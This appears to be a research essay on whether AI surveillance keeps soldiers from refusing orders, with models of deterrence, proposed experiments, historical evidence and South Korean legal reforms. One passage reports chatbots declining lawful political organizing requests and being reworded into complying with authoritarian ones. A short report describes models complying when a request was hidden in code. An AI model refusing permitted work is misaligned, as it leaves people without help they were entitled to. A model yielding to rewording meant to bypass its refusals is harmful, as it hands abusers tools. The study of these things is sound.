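Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. A soldier who expects the state to punish him even if he obeys has less to lose by refusing. The threat he faces depends on the hit rate, h, minus the rate at which the state punishes soldiers who obeyed, f. For a soldier who would be among the first five refusers in the 100-soldier example, refusing adds this much to his expected punishment:

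100 × (h − f)

If a captain punishes everyone in his company whatever they do, h and f are both 1, so fear of punishment gives nobody a reason to obey.

At a hit rate of 0.97 with no wrongful punishment, four soldiers refused and the unit held. Now suppose the state also punishes 5 percent of the soldiers who obey, and that these punishments don't use up the five it has for refusers. The difference is 0.92, so refusing adds only 92 to a soldier's expected punishment. The soldier with an aversion of 96, who obeyed before, now refuses as the fifth. The sixth refuser has an aversion of 95 and faces:

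100 × (0.97 × 5/6 − 0.05) ≈ 76

He refuses too, and so does everyone after him, until all 100 have refused. If wrongful punishments used up some of the state's five punishments, the threat to real refusers would be even weaker.

The unit holds only if the hit rate exceeds the wrongful punishment rate by more than 96 percentage points. If the state wrongly punished 5 percent of soldiers who obeyed, even a perfect hit rate would not be enough. With a hit rate of 97 percent, it would have to keep wrongful punishment below 1 percent. Doubling the penalty from 100 to 200 would leave nobody willing to refuse first at the same error rates. This assumes that soldiers who saw the state punish innocent comrades that harshly would not become more averse to its orders.

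The best cut-off therefore depends on which mechanism a ruler relies on. The table shows three invented settings for the force of 10,000 with 200 potential first refusers. It assumes the state punishes everyone the system flags.

| Cut-off | Hit rate | Rate of wrongful punishment | First refusers missed | Obedient soldiers punished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.97 | 0.20 | 6 | 1,960 | 0.77 |
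| Middle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 20 | 490 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.01 | 80 | 98 | 0.59 |

A ruler who relies on removal might choose the low cut-off, which misses only six people, if he can manage without the 1,960 others it flags. One who relies on deterrence would do better with the middle cut-off. None of the three cut-offs would keep the 100-soldier unit obedient.

How often the state punishes the wrong people depends on what it tries to punish. An officer who sees a man stay in the truck while the others climb out will rarely misjudge him. He is much more likely to misjudge a driver who says he got lost, or a soldier whose messages suggest he might refuse next month. A ruler could avoid most mistakes by punishing only open refusal, but his soldiers would then have more reason to refuse quietly.

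### When people overestimate the system

Deterrence depends on what soldiers believe about surveillance, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think that people overestimate what AI can see. Governments and technology companies portray AI as all-seeing, so people censor themselves far more than the state's real ability to watch them warrants. They call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. The bluff strengthens deterrence and isolation at little cost, but it produces the false loyalty that Kuran described and can collapse when people see the system fail.

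A soldier's confidence in AI monitoring can fall quickly. Suppose he thinks it 80 percent likely that the system catches 95 percent of refusers, as his officers claim, and 20 percent likely that it catches only 20 percent. On average, he expects it to catch 80 percent. Then he learns that a comrade faked an illness to avoid an operation and went unpunished. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should fall to 35 percent. If the whole company finds out and each soldier knows the others have too, they also have reason to expect more refusals from each other.

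Some evidence suggests that the effect of surveillance wears off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national social surveys. New surveillance significantly increased compliance at first, but the effect then diminished, and reinforcing the surveillance did not sustain it. They argue that people get used to surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk. An army of conscripts replaces many of its soldiers every year or two, so the effect might last longer there, unless older soldiers tell the new ones what the system misses.

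Surveillance can also help people coordinate. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong models a government that uses surveillance to decide whether to repress. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can create a climate of fear. But when citizens also have access to public information, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate and increase dissent.

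Soldiers' exaggerated belief in a monitoring system is still useful to a ruler while it lasts. He may need it only for the few hours when he orders them to clear a square, so showing that the system is mostly bluff does not show that it will fail that day.

### Evidence that digital surveillance reduces unrest

Beraja and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the sceptics. They linked Chinese police purchases of facial recognition to reports of local unrest since the early 2010s. Police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. Because certain weather makes local unrest more likely when there is unrest elsewhere in China, they tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

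An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter. A similar increase in purchases of AI combined with surveillance cameras cut it by half, although cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other government agencies did not reduce unrest significantly, which suggests that the results don't just reflect better-run or richer local governments.

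Because the weather was effectively random but the purchases were not, some other difference between places could explain part of the result. The quarter reduction is significant at only the 10 percent level in two of the four versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues say facial recognition is only one component of China's coercive capacity, and they don't think the country's stability rests mainly on AI. They also can't tell whether the effect comes from police identifying new faces at protests, following suspects in their daily lives or frightening people into staying at home.

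Their findings are more compatible with the sceptical case than they first appear. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already has on file, which is what facial recognition does. They doubt that it can find unknown opponents among millions of people. An army already has a photograph, name, rank and posting for every soldier. Software should therefore be much better at establishing who refused than at predicting who will, which makes it more useful for deterring refusal than for removing likely refusers in advance.

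Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, is more optimistic that surveillance can identify opponents. He argues that rulers who don't know who opposes them have to buy off the population as a whole. Digital surveillance lets them identify radical opponents and repress them individually, so he predicts more targeted repression and less spending that benefits everyone.

The same substitution could be dangerous in an army. A ruler who trusted his software might cut the pay and privileges that keep ordinary soldiers loyal, so they would lose less if he dismissed them. If this lowered the penalty for refusing in the 100-soldier example from 100 to 90, eleven soldiers would refuse even if the state was certain to catch them. Because the state can punish only five, nearly everyone else would then refuse too.

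Technology also helps dissidents, and Dragu and Lupu (2020) account for this in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. In their model, an opposition group decides how much effort to put into organizing, and a government decides how much to put into preventing it. New technology makes both easier. When the opposition organizes more, the government has more reason to repress, but when the government represses more, the opposition has less reason to organize. Technology therefore increases preventive repression both by making repression easier and by making organizing easier. They also find that the government becomes more likely to stop the opposition before it can mobilize.

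This result is theoretical and concerns governments and citizens. Applied to soldiers, it implies, as does the evidence on secret police, that an army may seldom receive orders it would refuse. Dragu and Lupu similarly note that a fall in the number of protesters shot could reflect fewer protests rather than greater respect for human rights.

Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the AI-driven cameras Iran installed to enforce its dress code after the 2022 protests did not prevent the uprising of January 2026. To suppress it, the regime still needed men who were willing to fire.

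### Chatbots that decline to help people organize

AI can also hinder collective action without watching anyone. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten language models on requests from imaginary citizens for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Some requests were for help expressing an opinion, such as writing a statement about a policy, and others were for help organizing people, such as for a petition about the same policy.

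| | Opinion requests declined | Organizing requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Four models developed in China | 32.6% | 59.7% |
| Four models developed in the US | 0.5% | 15.0% |

The Chinese-developed models declined more than half of the organizing requests even when the activity supported the government. They also declined 86 percent of requests set in China, compared with 24 percent of otherwise identical requests set in a foreign democracy. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the models more often gave evasive answers instead of declining, so an audit that counted only outright refusals would miss much of the effect. Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused these patterns, and the American models showed weaker versions of both.

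This is a form of isolation, because it targets the step that turns private opinions into joint action. Its effect on soldiers would probably be small, since a soldier who wants his company to sign a petition can write it by hand, as sailors did with the round robin. The study's more important finding for monitoring may be that three of the Chinese models correctly identified about 95 percent of the requests that were critical but did not involve organizing. Software that can make this distinction could help a security service separate soldiers who complain from soldiers who are organizing others.

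Software might also decline to help a ruler. Liu and colleagues found that some models declined a large share of a separate set of 144 requests related to authoritarian politics. But rewording got the Chinese-developed models to comply with 74.5 percent of the English requests they had first declined. Claude and Gemini, two of the American models, were much more resistant to rewording. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a commercial model could refuse to do a ruler's monitoring, although he may be able to switch to one that complies.

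### From citizens to soldiers

Nearly all this evidence is about systems that watch citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems in detail, including American license plate readers, British facial recognition vans, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. Only one of the six, Israel's Lavender, belongs to an army, which has used it to mark suspected militants in Gaza, not to watch its own soldiers.

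The list provides little evidence about whether armies use AI to monitor their own troops, because Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, which a secret counterintelligence program would not have. They do report that human oversight of these systems often failed because the people using them didn't follow the rules. This could easily happen in an army too, and a security service whose staff approve every alert without checking it would punish many obedient soldiers.

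The Chinese grid workers are the closest reported case, because they are state employees whom the government watches to make sure they do their jobs. Tracking their phones shows whether they turned up. Tracking soldiers' phones would expose some quiet refusal, such as a driver who parks around the corner and claims to be lost, but not a soldier who arrives on time and deliberately aims to miss.

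## Testing which mechanism does the work

Monitoring could keep an army obedient by removing the soldiers who would have refused orders, frightening them, or keeping the other soldiers from finding out about them. The army looks much the same in each case, so researchers have to change one mechanism at a time and see whether refusals return.

### What each mechanism predicts

If monitoring prevents refusals by removing soldiers, the number of refusals prevented should rise with the number of soldiers removed and depend on who they are. The useful comparison is with a unit that loses the same number of people at random. In the 100-soldier example, at a hit rate of 0.96, secretly transferring the four most averse soldiers stopped the cascade, but transferring four at random would stop it only about 19 percent of the time. The effect should also be just as large if nobody in the unit knows the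 system exists.

Deterrence works only if soldiers believe they are being monitored. Its effect should appear before the system has caught anyone and should depend on soldiers' beliefs about the system, accurate or not. A fake system should deter as well as a real one until soldiers see someone refuse and go unpunished. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes can become less willing to defer to it.

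If isolation causes the effect of monitoring, that effect should shrink after a public signal, such as an announcement that most of the company objects to the order, even if the hit rate and the penalty stay the same. Giving each soldier the same information privately should reduce the effect less.

But a public signal can also weaken deterrence, because it leads soldiers to expect safety in numbers. Researchers therefore have to look at whose behavior changes. Deterrence stops the first refusers from refusing, whereas isolation can leave them just as willing to refuse but without anyone joining them, because the other soldiers don't expect anyone else to refuse.

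### An experiment with volunteers

Suppose ten volunteers sit in separate cubicles. In each round, the researchers order everyone to press a key. Pressing it costs two volunteers $8, five $6 and three nothing, and each volunteer knows only their own cost. Anyone who refuses keeps the money but risks a $10 fine. The researchers can fine at most two people per round. Volunteers can message each other for five minutes before the order, and then all choose at the same time.

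Without monitoring, the researchers identify each refuser with a probability of 70 percent, so someone who refuses alone faces an expected fine of $7. The two people for whom obeying costs $8 are the first refusers, because they would refuse even alone. The five for whom it costs $6 refuse only if they expect at least two others to, because the expected fine falls to about $5.86 when three people refuse.

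The experiment varies monitoring in three ways:

- **None.** Nobody reads the messages.
- **Claimed.** The group hears that software may be reading its messages, moving likely refusers to another task before the order, and identifying everyone who refuses. In fact there is no software.
- **Real.** The group hears the same announcement, and it is true. The software moves two people before the order.

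The researchers can avoid lying by telling volunteers that the software is running in half of the groups that hear the announcement. A volunteer who believes this will put his risk of identification at 85 percent. Refusing alone then has an expected cost of $8.50, just enough to deter those who would otherwise refuse first.

The experiment also varies how volunteers receive information. Before the order, every volunteer learns that seven of the original ten would lose money by obeying. In half of the groups, this appears on each person's screen, with no indication of whether anyone else has seen it. In the other half, a loudspeaker announces it to all the cubicles.

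The main outcome is how many people refuse, and which ones. The researchers should also count messages about refusing, and pay volunteers for accurately predicting how many others will refuse and how likely a refuser is to be identified. After the last round, they can use the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1967. Each volunteer states in advance whether he would refuse if nobody else did, if one other person did, and so on, and the computer carries out the choice that applies, for real money. This measures thresholds before anyone acts, so the researchers don't have to infer them from the result.

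Experiments should separately record what each person chose, what the others saw, and whether the order succeeded. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Groups of five language models played a game in which cooperating was rewarded only if at least three cooperated. A program reversed some players' choices, and the reversed choices were what the others saw and what determined the result. When it reversed the choices of four of the five players, groups succeeded 12 percent of the time, but their original choices would have succeeded 78 percent of the time. Anyone who saw only the results would have thought that the players had mostly stopped cooperating. Similarly, a commander who quietly replaces refusers could make it look as if the force had obeyed.

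The table shows what each mechanism predicts if it works alone.

| Comparison | Removal | Deterrence | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed monitoring against none | No difference | Fewer refusals from the first round | Fewer refusals, mainly when information is private |
| Real monitoring against claimed | Fewer refusals, if the software moves the right people | Little difference at first | Little difference |
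| Public information against private, under monitoring | Little difference | Some increase, if people count on safety in numbers | Refusals return to nearly the unmonitored level |
| Who stops refusing | The people moved, and anyone who was relying on them | The $8 people, and anyone who was relying on them | Only the $6 people |
| Which estimate changes | Neither, if the transfers stay secret | The risk of being identified | The number of others who will refuse |

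Later rounds provide another test. In groups where the monitoring is only claimed, deterrence should fade as people notice that some refusers go unfined.

The experiment would have to be large because members of a group influence each other, so the researchers have to treat each group as a single observation. Suppose that four or more people refuse in 60 percent of unmonitored groups, that monitoring cuts this to 30 percent when information is private, and that it has no effect when information is public. Reliably detecting that difference in monitoring's effect would take about 80 groups of ten in each of the six combinations, or 4,800 volunteers, about four times the 1,234 students Cantoni and colleagues had in Hong Kong.

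### What could mislead the researchers

A loudspeaker message might raise refusals by giving everyone a shared moment to act, rather than through what it tells them. *The Power of Sunspots*, a coordination experiment by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, found that random public signals unrelated to the payoffs could still steer people's choices. To test this, some groups should hear an announcement with no useful content, such as the time of day. If refusals rise as much as they do after the real message, people are not responding to news of each other's objections.

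The opposite result would also be hard to interpret. If public and private information led to similar behavior, as they did for Heinemann and colleagues, isolation might not matter much, or volunteers in a laboratory might easily guess what the others are thinking.

Whether refusal spreads could depend on the mix of people in each group, as in Granovetter's crowds. Assigning the costs gives every group the same mix of costs, but people will still differ in courage, so the researchers should also assign them to groups at random.

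Assigned costs also have a drawback, because volunteers who refuse to obey in order to save $6 may tell us little about soldiers who refuse on principle to shoot at a crowd. The researchers could run a second version in which obeying cancels a donation to a charity the volunteer chose. This would be closer to a moral objection, but they would no longer know exactly how much each volunteer minded obeying.

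The design also leaves out quiet refusal. If volunteers could claim that the key was broken, many of the reluctant ones probably would, leaving fewer open refusals for monitoring to prevent. Even a perfect version of the experiment would show only which mechanisms can work, and perhaps which is strongest among strangers with little at stake, not how large the effects are in an army.

### Simulated soldiers

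Language models playing soldiers would be far cheaper than 4,800 volunteers, and they can help with the design. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve an experiment before people take part. Simulated volunteers might reveal, for example, that the rule about fines is easy to misread. Simpler programs that follow the formula can check that the chosen costs and fines produce the predictions in the table.

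Using language models to estimate how people would behave is much riskier, because the models' responses vary too little. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that its agents reproduced the main effects in human data well, but that their responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. It recommends human participants for research on the extremes of a distribution, where first refusers are. Suppose soldiers' aversion to an order averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and anyone above 90 would refuse first. A force of 10,000 would then contain about 230 first refusers, but it would contain none if the standard deviation were 20 times smaller.

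Simulated groups also seem slow to abandon a norm. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents conformed to a norm until one of them publicly opposed it and asked whether others shared its concerns. For seven of the eight models, this set off a cascade less than 26 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced cascades in 6 percent of cases and Kimi-K2.7 in none of 100 scenarios, while GPT-4o produced them in 48 percent. If a simulated battalion obeys even without monitoring, there are no refusals for monitoring to prevent, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that monitoring is harmless. A researcher who compared the simulated battalion with a real monitored one might instead conclude that the monitoring had failed.

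Matching the total number of refusers would not be enough either, because removal depends on which members refuse. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people who had played a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, and found that agents can reproduce what a group does without reproducing what its members do. A simulation using such agents could therefore get the effect of removal wrong even if it matched the number of refusers.

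A basic check is whether agents respond to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether agents cooperate more when the shared risk is larger and adjust to how others behave, or follow fixed defaults. Researchers could run the same check here by varying the fine from $0 to $20. If the agents refuse equally often at every level, the experiment can't be used to study deterrence.

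Small changes in wording or setup may also matter. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures whether such changes grow or fade as agents interact, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should not rely on results they haven't checked in this way. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) has agents repeat published experiments on people and finds that current agents fall short of human behavior in specific ways. But a model that behaves like Milgram's participants may have been trained on accounts of his experiments, so success on a famous experiment would be weak evidence about a new one.

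### Informers in East Germany and Poland

Researchers can't assign secret police to places at random, but historical accidents sometimes create similar conditions. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used the Stasi's administrative structure to compare places with more and fewer spies. They found that denser spying lowered trust in other people and in institutions, and that this effect persisted after reunification. The version published in 2021 also reported lower incomes and more unemployment.

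Lower trust is consistent with isolation, since people who suspect each other are less likely to discuss refusing. But the study measured trust among civilians, years after the Stasi had gone, and did not measure whether anyone refused an order.

Evidence from communist Poland is closer to refusal. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski 2022) studies 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia and measures sabotage by how little people produced during "voluntary" Saturday work, which was compulsory in practice. Many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing, which is a civilian form of quiet refusal. Each additional secret police officer was associated with slightly less sabotage (0.07 standard deviations) and slightly more protest (0.09).

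The secret police might have sent more officers to restless places, so Hager and Krakowski looked for a source of surveillance unrelated to local unrest. The secret police had blackmailed or recruited some Catholic priests, who spied on their parishioners and helped recruit other informers. The Church, which opposed the regime, decided where priests served, usually to fill a vacancy, so places with a corrupted priest got more surveillance more or less by chance.

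This analysis at first supported both results, but a 2024 correction weakened the evidence for the effect on protest. Hager and Krakowski had left some control variables out of the second stage of the calculation. With them included, the estimated effect of an officer on protest fell from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on sabotage remained. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analysis has few observations and that other parts of the study still support the effect on protest. It is therefore uncertain whether surveillance provokes protest.

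The drop in sabotage does not show which mechanism caused it. People may have feared being caught, or the secret police may have arrested the worst offenders. Hager and Krakowski suggest that protesters avoided sabotage to avoid giving the regime an excuse for violence. But their sabotage data end in 1979, before the Solidarność strikes in their main protest data, though they say protest data from the 1970s show the same pattern. Managers in closely watched towns may also have exaggerated how much work people had done.

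Their explanation for the protests conflicts with the isolation mechanism. Because anyone might be an informer, people had a reason to prove that they weren't, and one dissident did so by going on a public hunger strike. A soldier whose comrades suspected him of informing might similarly try to clear his name by refusing an order. Replacing informers with software would remove this reason to refuse, because soldiers would no longer suspect one another.

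The Polish case also does not show what dense surveillance would do. Thomson (2024) argues that after Stalin's death the Polish secret police had too few agents and informers to monitor opponents effectively.

A better natural experiment would use an army whose archives are now open. Some units must have lost a political officer to illness or retirement, and others a secret informer. Soldiers may feel safer when a known officer leaves, but they notice nothing when a secret informer does, even though the security service loses information. If refusals rose only after known officers left, that would point to deterrence or isolation, but if they also rose after secret informers left, removal must have been preventing some of them. But refusals are rare and officers have reasons not to record them, so even a large archive might contain too few.

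### What an AI evaluation should report

Evaluations of AI systems usually measure how accurately a system performs a task, such as finding disloyal soldiers in a set of messages. This covers one part of removal and very little of deterrence or isolation. The table compares three invented systems. The penalty is 100, and a soldier with an aversion of 50 is deciding whether to refuse alone.

| System | Refusers identified | Identified refusers whom officers punish | Actual risk | Risk soldiers expect | Does he refuse? |
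|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 38% | 38% | Yes |
| B | 60% | 90% | 54% | 54% | No |
| C | 20% | 90% | 18% | 80% | No |

The most accurate system is the only one that fails to deter him. Judging the systems by accuracy would overstate the danger of system A, because officers often do nothing about its alerts, and understate that of system C, because soldiers greatly overestimate it. The Journal of Democracy's summary of Lian's October 2026 article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes the similar point that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

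An evaluation should therefore report the hit rate and the rate of false accusations at the cut-off a security service would use, along with how the testers knew who was disloyal. It should also cover how quickly the system identifies refusers and whether it can establish who refused first. Finally, it should report how many people have to handle an alert before anyone is punished, and what happens if some of them refuse.

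Evaluators should compare the system with the informers and political officers that a force already has. A system that finds 60 percent of first refusers adds little if informers already find 55 percent and these are mostly the same people, but it adds a lot if they are mostly different people. Evaluators should also say whether a cascade was likely without the system.

To test isolation, an evaluator could run the experiment above with volunteers and measure changes in how much they say to each other and in how many others they think would refuse. This would not require measuring detection.

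A researcher reports in the newsletter Free Systems that some leading AI models refused authoritarian requests when he asked directly, but all of them complied when he hid the request in code. His test measures how easily a ruler could obtain monitoring software, not whether the software would stop security forces from refusing orders.

### Testing without helping a ruler

Nobody should train a loyalty detector on real soldiers or police officers to find out whether one would work. The training data would have to identify people who had refused orders or might refuse them, and anyone who obtained it could punish them. The evaluation would also create the tool it was meant to assess. Serving personnel can't freely decline a request that comes through their superiors, so they shouldn't take part in the experiment either, even as volunteers.

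Evaluators can instead test existing models on messages from civilian volunteers who play assigned roles. This is less realistic and will probably make detection look easier than it is, because people pretending to hide their opinions have less reason to be careful than people who are really hiding them. Evaluators should delete the messages afterwards, since these too could help train a detector.

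A ruler could use published details of the experiments, such as the wording of the announcement that frightened volunteers most or the exact hit rate at which groups stopped refusing. Researchers could instead publish which mechanisms worked and how uncertain the estimates are, and share the announcements and settings only with reviewers who need to check them.

Keeping everything secret would also help rulers, who can run tests on their own troops. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend explaining publicly and repeatedly what these systems can and can't do, and publicizing their failures, so that people stop believing the bluff. This advice needs care when it reaches soldiers, because a man who refuses after reading that the software misses most people may be one of those it catches, or his sergeant may see him.

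Exaggeration may be the more common danger. A headline that AI can identify disloyal soldiers with 95 percent accuracy could deter soldiers in an army that has no such software. Researchers who publish such a figure should say in the same sentence whom they tested and how much those people had to hide.

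## Protecting lawful refusal where forces are monitored

Safeguards for soldiers who refuse unlawful orders have to match how monitoring keeps soldiers obedient. A court that reinstates a dismissed sergeant helps if the ruler keeps control by dismissing soldiers, but it does little for soldiers who obey because each thinks he is alone in objecting.

### Dismissals, transfers and political screening

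To keep the army from removing soldiers for their political opinions, a legislature can forbid it to screen for those opinions and let an independent body review dismissals. The army could still investigate soldiers for contact with a foreign agent or for threatening to shoot a colleague, but not for their opinion of the president.

A ban on screening soldiers for their opinions is hard to enforce, because software can do this even if no one designed it to. A system that learns to predict "unreliability" from past dismissals may pick out soldiers who complain about orders. An auditor would have to check whether the system flags critics of the government more often than other soldiers with similar records.

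Independent review can work, but it is slow. In December 2025 South Korea's defense ministry suspended Colonel Yoo Jae-won for two months over his part in the martial law operation of December 2024. He had told his section chiefs to stay behind, told a superior he would not cross the Han River, and waited at the southern end of a bridge. A disciplinary committee at first found no grounds to punish him, but the ministry asked it to reconsider. A Seoul court cancelled the suspension almost nine months later, according to Segye Ilbo's *軍간부 ‘계엄징계’ 불복 첫 승소… 유재원 대령, 정직 2개월 취소*. The ruling restored his record, but one that came so late would not deter a ruler who only wanted a reluctant colonel out of the way for one night.

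Review also has to cover transfers. In the example of the two men by the tailgate, the security service posted them to a supply depot, and armies seldom have to justify a posting. Each transfer may look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer needs to see the overall pattern. Suppose a force of 10,000 transfers 300 soldiers a month and its software has flagged 400. If the flags played no part, about 12 of the 300 would be flagged soldiers. If 150 are, the reviewer should ask why. A stricter rule would freeze a flagged soldier's transfer until the review ended, but still let the army take away his weapon or his access to secrets.

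In August 2026 South Korea also dissolved its monitoring agency, the Defense Counterintelligence Command, and divided the agency's counterintelligence, security and investigation work among three bodies, according to HeadTopics' *계엄법 개정 무산과 군인 항고 행진, 한국의 내란 청산은 여전히 미완*, a summary of a Korean newspaper report. This makes it harder for one commander to both find and investigate suspects, but all three bodies remain within the defense establishment.

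Review also protects soldiers who obeyed. By 2 December 2026 the South Korean ministry had disciplined 50 people over martial law, 36 of them generals, and all but one were contesting the discipline. A former special forces battalion commander accused the authorities of purging soldiers who had faithfully followed orders. Whatever the merits of his case, a review body that heard only from soldiers who had refused orders would look partisan and probably wouldn't survive a change of government.

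### What the law says about refusing

Legal protection is the main safeguard for soldiers who might be deterred from refusing unlawful orders. American soldiers must obey lawful orders under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The Manual for Courts-Martial allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The inference does not extend to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys a criminal order cannot use the order as a defense if he knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

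Germany's Soldiers Act is more generous. It forbids a soldier to follow an order that would require him to commit a crime, and lets him refuse one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. It excuses a soldier who wrongly believes that an order is of this kind only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to challenge the order by legal means. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court sided with a major who, about two years earlier, had refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq.

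In South Korea, Article 24 of the Framework Act on Military Status and Service forbids superiors to give unlawful orders, while Article 25 requires soldiers to obey official orders. In September 2025, Ahn Gyu-back, then the defense minister, and nine other lawmakers proposed changing Article 25. Soldiers would have had to follow only "legitimate orders" and could have refused "clearly unlawful" ones without harm to their careers, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. An opposition lawmaker warned that this could damage the command system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*.

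The ministry's proposals then became more cautious. In February 2026 it suggested wording that would let soldiers object when an order's legality was disputed. By June it was considering a procedure in which a soldier first objects, the order is assessed, and the soldier may then refuse it in specific cases, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. None of this had become law by December, when HeadTopics reported that soldiers still had no right to refuse and no procedure for objecting.

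Even uncertain legal protection could matter. In the 100-soldier example, suppose the state identifies every refuser, but soldiers think there is some chance that a court will cancel the punishment and compensate them in full. If they put that chance at 4 percent, the fifth refuser's expected penalty falls to 96, he refuses, and nearly everyone else follows. If the penalty were 200 instead of 100, they would have to put the chance at 52 percent for the same result. Months in a cell before the hearing count as part of the penalty, so a slow court protects soldiers less, even when it rules in their favor.

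South Korean soldiers who have followed the trials since 2024 could draw conflicting lessons from them. In September 2026 a court sentenced five senior commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison, which shows that obeying can be dangerous too. Kwak Jong-keun, who had sent troops to the Assembly but had not carried out the order to drag lawmakers out, received nine years. Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) reported that Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who made his troops wait at a bridge, became a suspect in July. But the court that cancelled Yoo's suspension accepted that an officer who can't openly refuse may delay an unlawful order, carry out only part of it or keep his subordinates out of it. It reasoned that such resistance will inevitably look like partial obedience, so a disciplinary body should judge the whole course of events.

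### Knowing in time

A right to refuse unlawful orders is of little use to a soldier who can't tell whether an order is unlawful. South Korea's Supreme Court ruled on 19 November 2026 that the declaration of martial law had been unconstitutional and unlawful beyond doubt, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. The ruling came nearly two years after the troops needed to know, within minutes, whether the declaration was lawful.

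Three weeks before that ruling, a lower court had acquitted eight senior officers because they had not clearly known that martial law was unlawful. The lawyer Park Yong-heul, in *위헌적인 명령이라도 일단 따르고 몰랐다고 하면 된다?*, objects that the president's announcement, in which he talked of wiping out "anti-state forces", should have made them suspicious. OhmyNews' *'12·3 내란' 혐의 군인 무죄 판결, 재판부는 역사 잊었나?* cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision that ignorance does not excuse someone who could have checked but made no effort to. Under that decision, the effort required also depends on the person's abilities and the group he belongs to. This seems right for an army, since a general has staff lawyers and a private in a truck may not even have a phone signal.

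A rule that soldiers can apply themselves may protect them better than a general right to refuse. South Korea adopted one in July 2025, when it changed the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval (International IDEA, *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach*, 2025). A corporal at the gate can apply this rule without interpreting the constitution, by asking aloud in front of his squad whether the Speaker has agreed.

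Such rules tend to cover only the previous crisis. In December 2024 troops also went to the election commission and a private polling company's office, and a rule about the Assembly would not have covered whether they should enter those buildings. Training can cover more situations. In May 2026 the Assembly made instruction in the constitution and related law compulsory for soldiers, according to Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다*. If a unit takes the class together, each soldier also learns that the others know the law.

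The ministry's idea of objecting before refusing also has the benefit of delaying orders. If an order passes through five officers, and each objects and waits 30 minutes for an answer, it arrives two and a half hours late. The Assembly needed about that long to vote down martial law. But the procedure gives a soldier little protection if the superior who gave the order also decides whether it is lawful. Delay can also lead to deaths when the order is to evacuate a town, so a workable version would have to exempt orders to rescue people or hold fire.

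### Telling everyone at once

Soldiers who are isolated from one another need information that they receive together. A chief justice's televised statement that troops may not enter the parliament would therefore help them more than a confidential legal hotline that gives each soldier the same advice.

A vote in parliament is a similar public signal, and it has legal force. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. The vote in December 2024 almost didn't happen, because soldiers were already inside the building. *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026) describes how a security officer held on to two soldiers as they pushed past the staff, while lawmakers passed the resolution.

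In 2026, six South Korean parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which martial law would have lapsed if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. At present, a president can keep his emergency powers by keeping lawmakers out of the building, but under the amendment he would have lost them if the Assembly could not vote. The amendment needed 191 votes in a chamber of 286, and the main opposition party stopped it in May with a boycott and then a filibuster, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. On the second anniversary of martial law, President Lee Jae Myung was still promising safeguards through constitutional revision, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026). Even if the amendment had passed, its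 48-hour limit would have been long compared with an operation that was meant to succeed overnight.

Soldiers can also use a confidential channel to a body outside the army. In Germany any soldier may write directly to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who does not process anonymous letters but can keep the writer's name from the army. American law protects service members who contact a member of Congress or an inspector general, if the communication is lawful.

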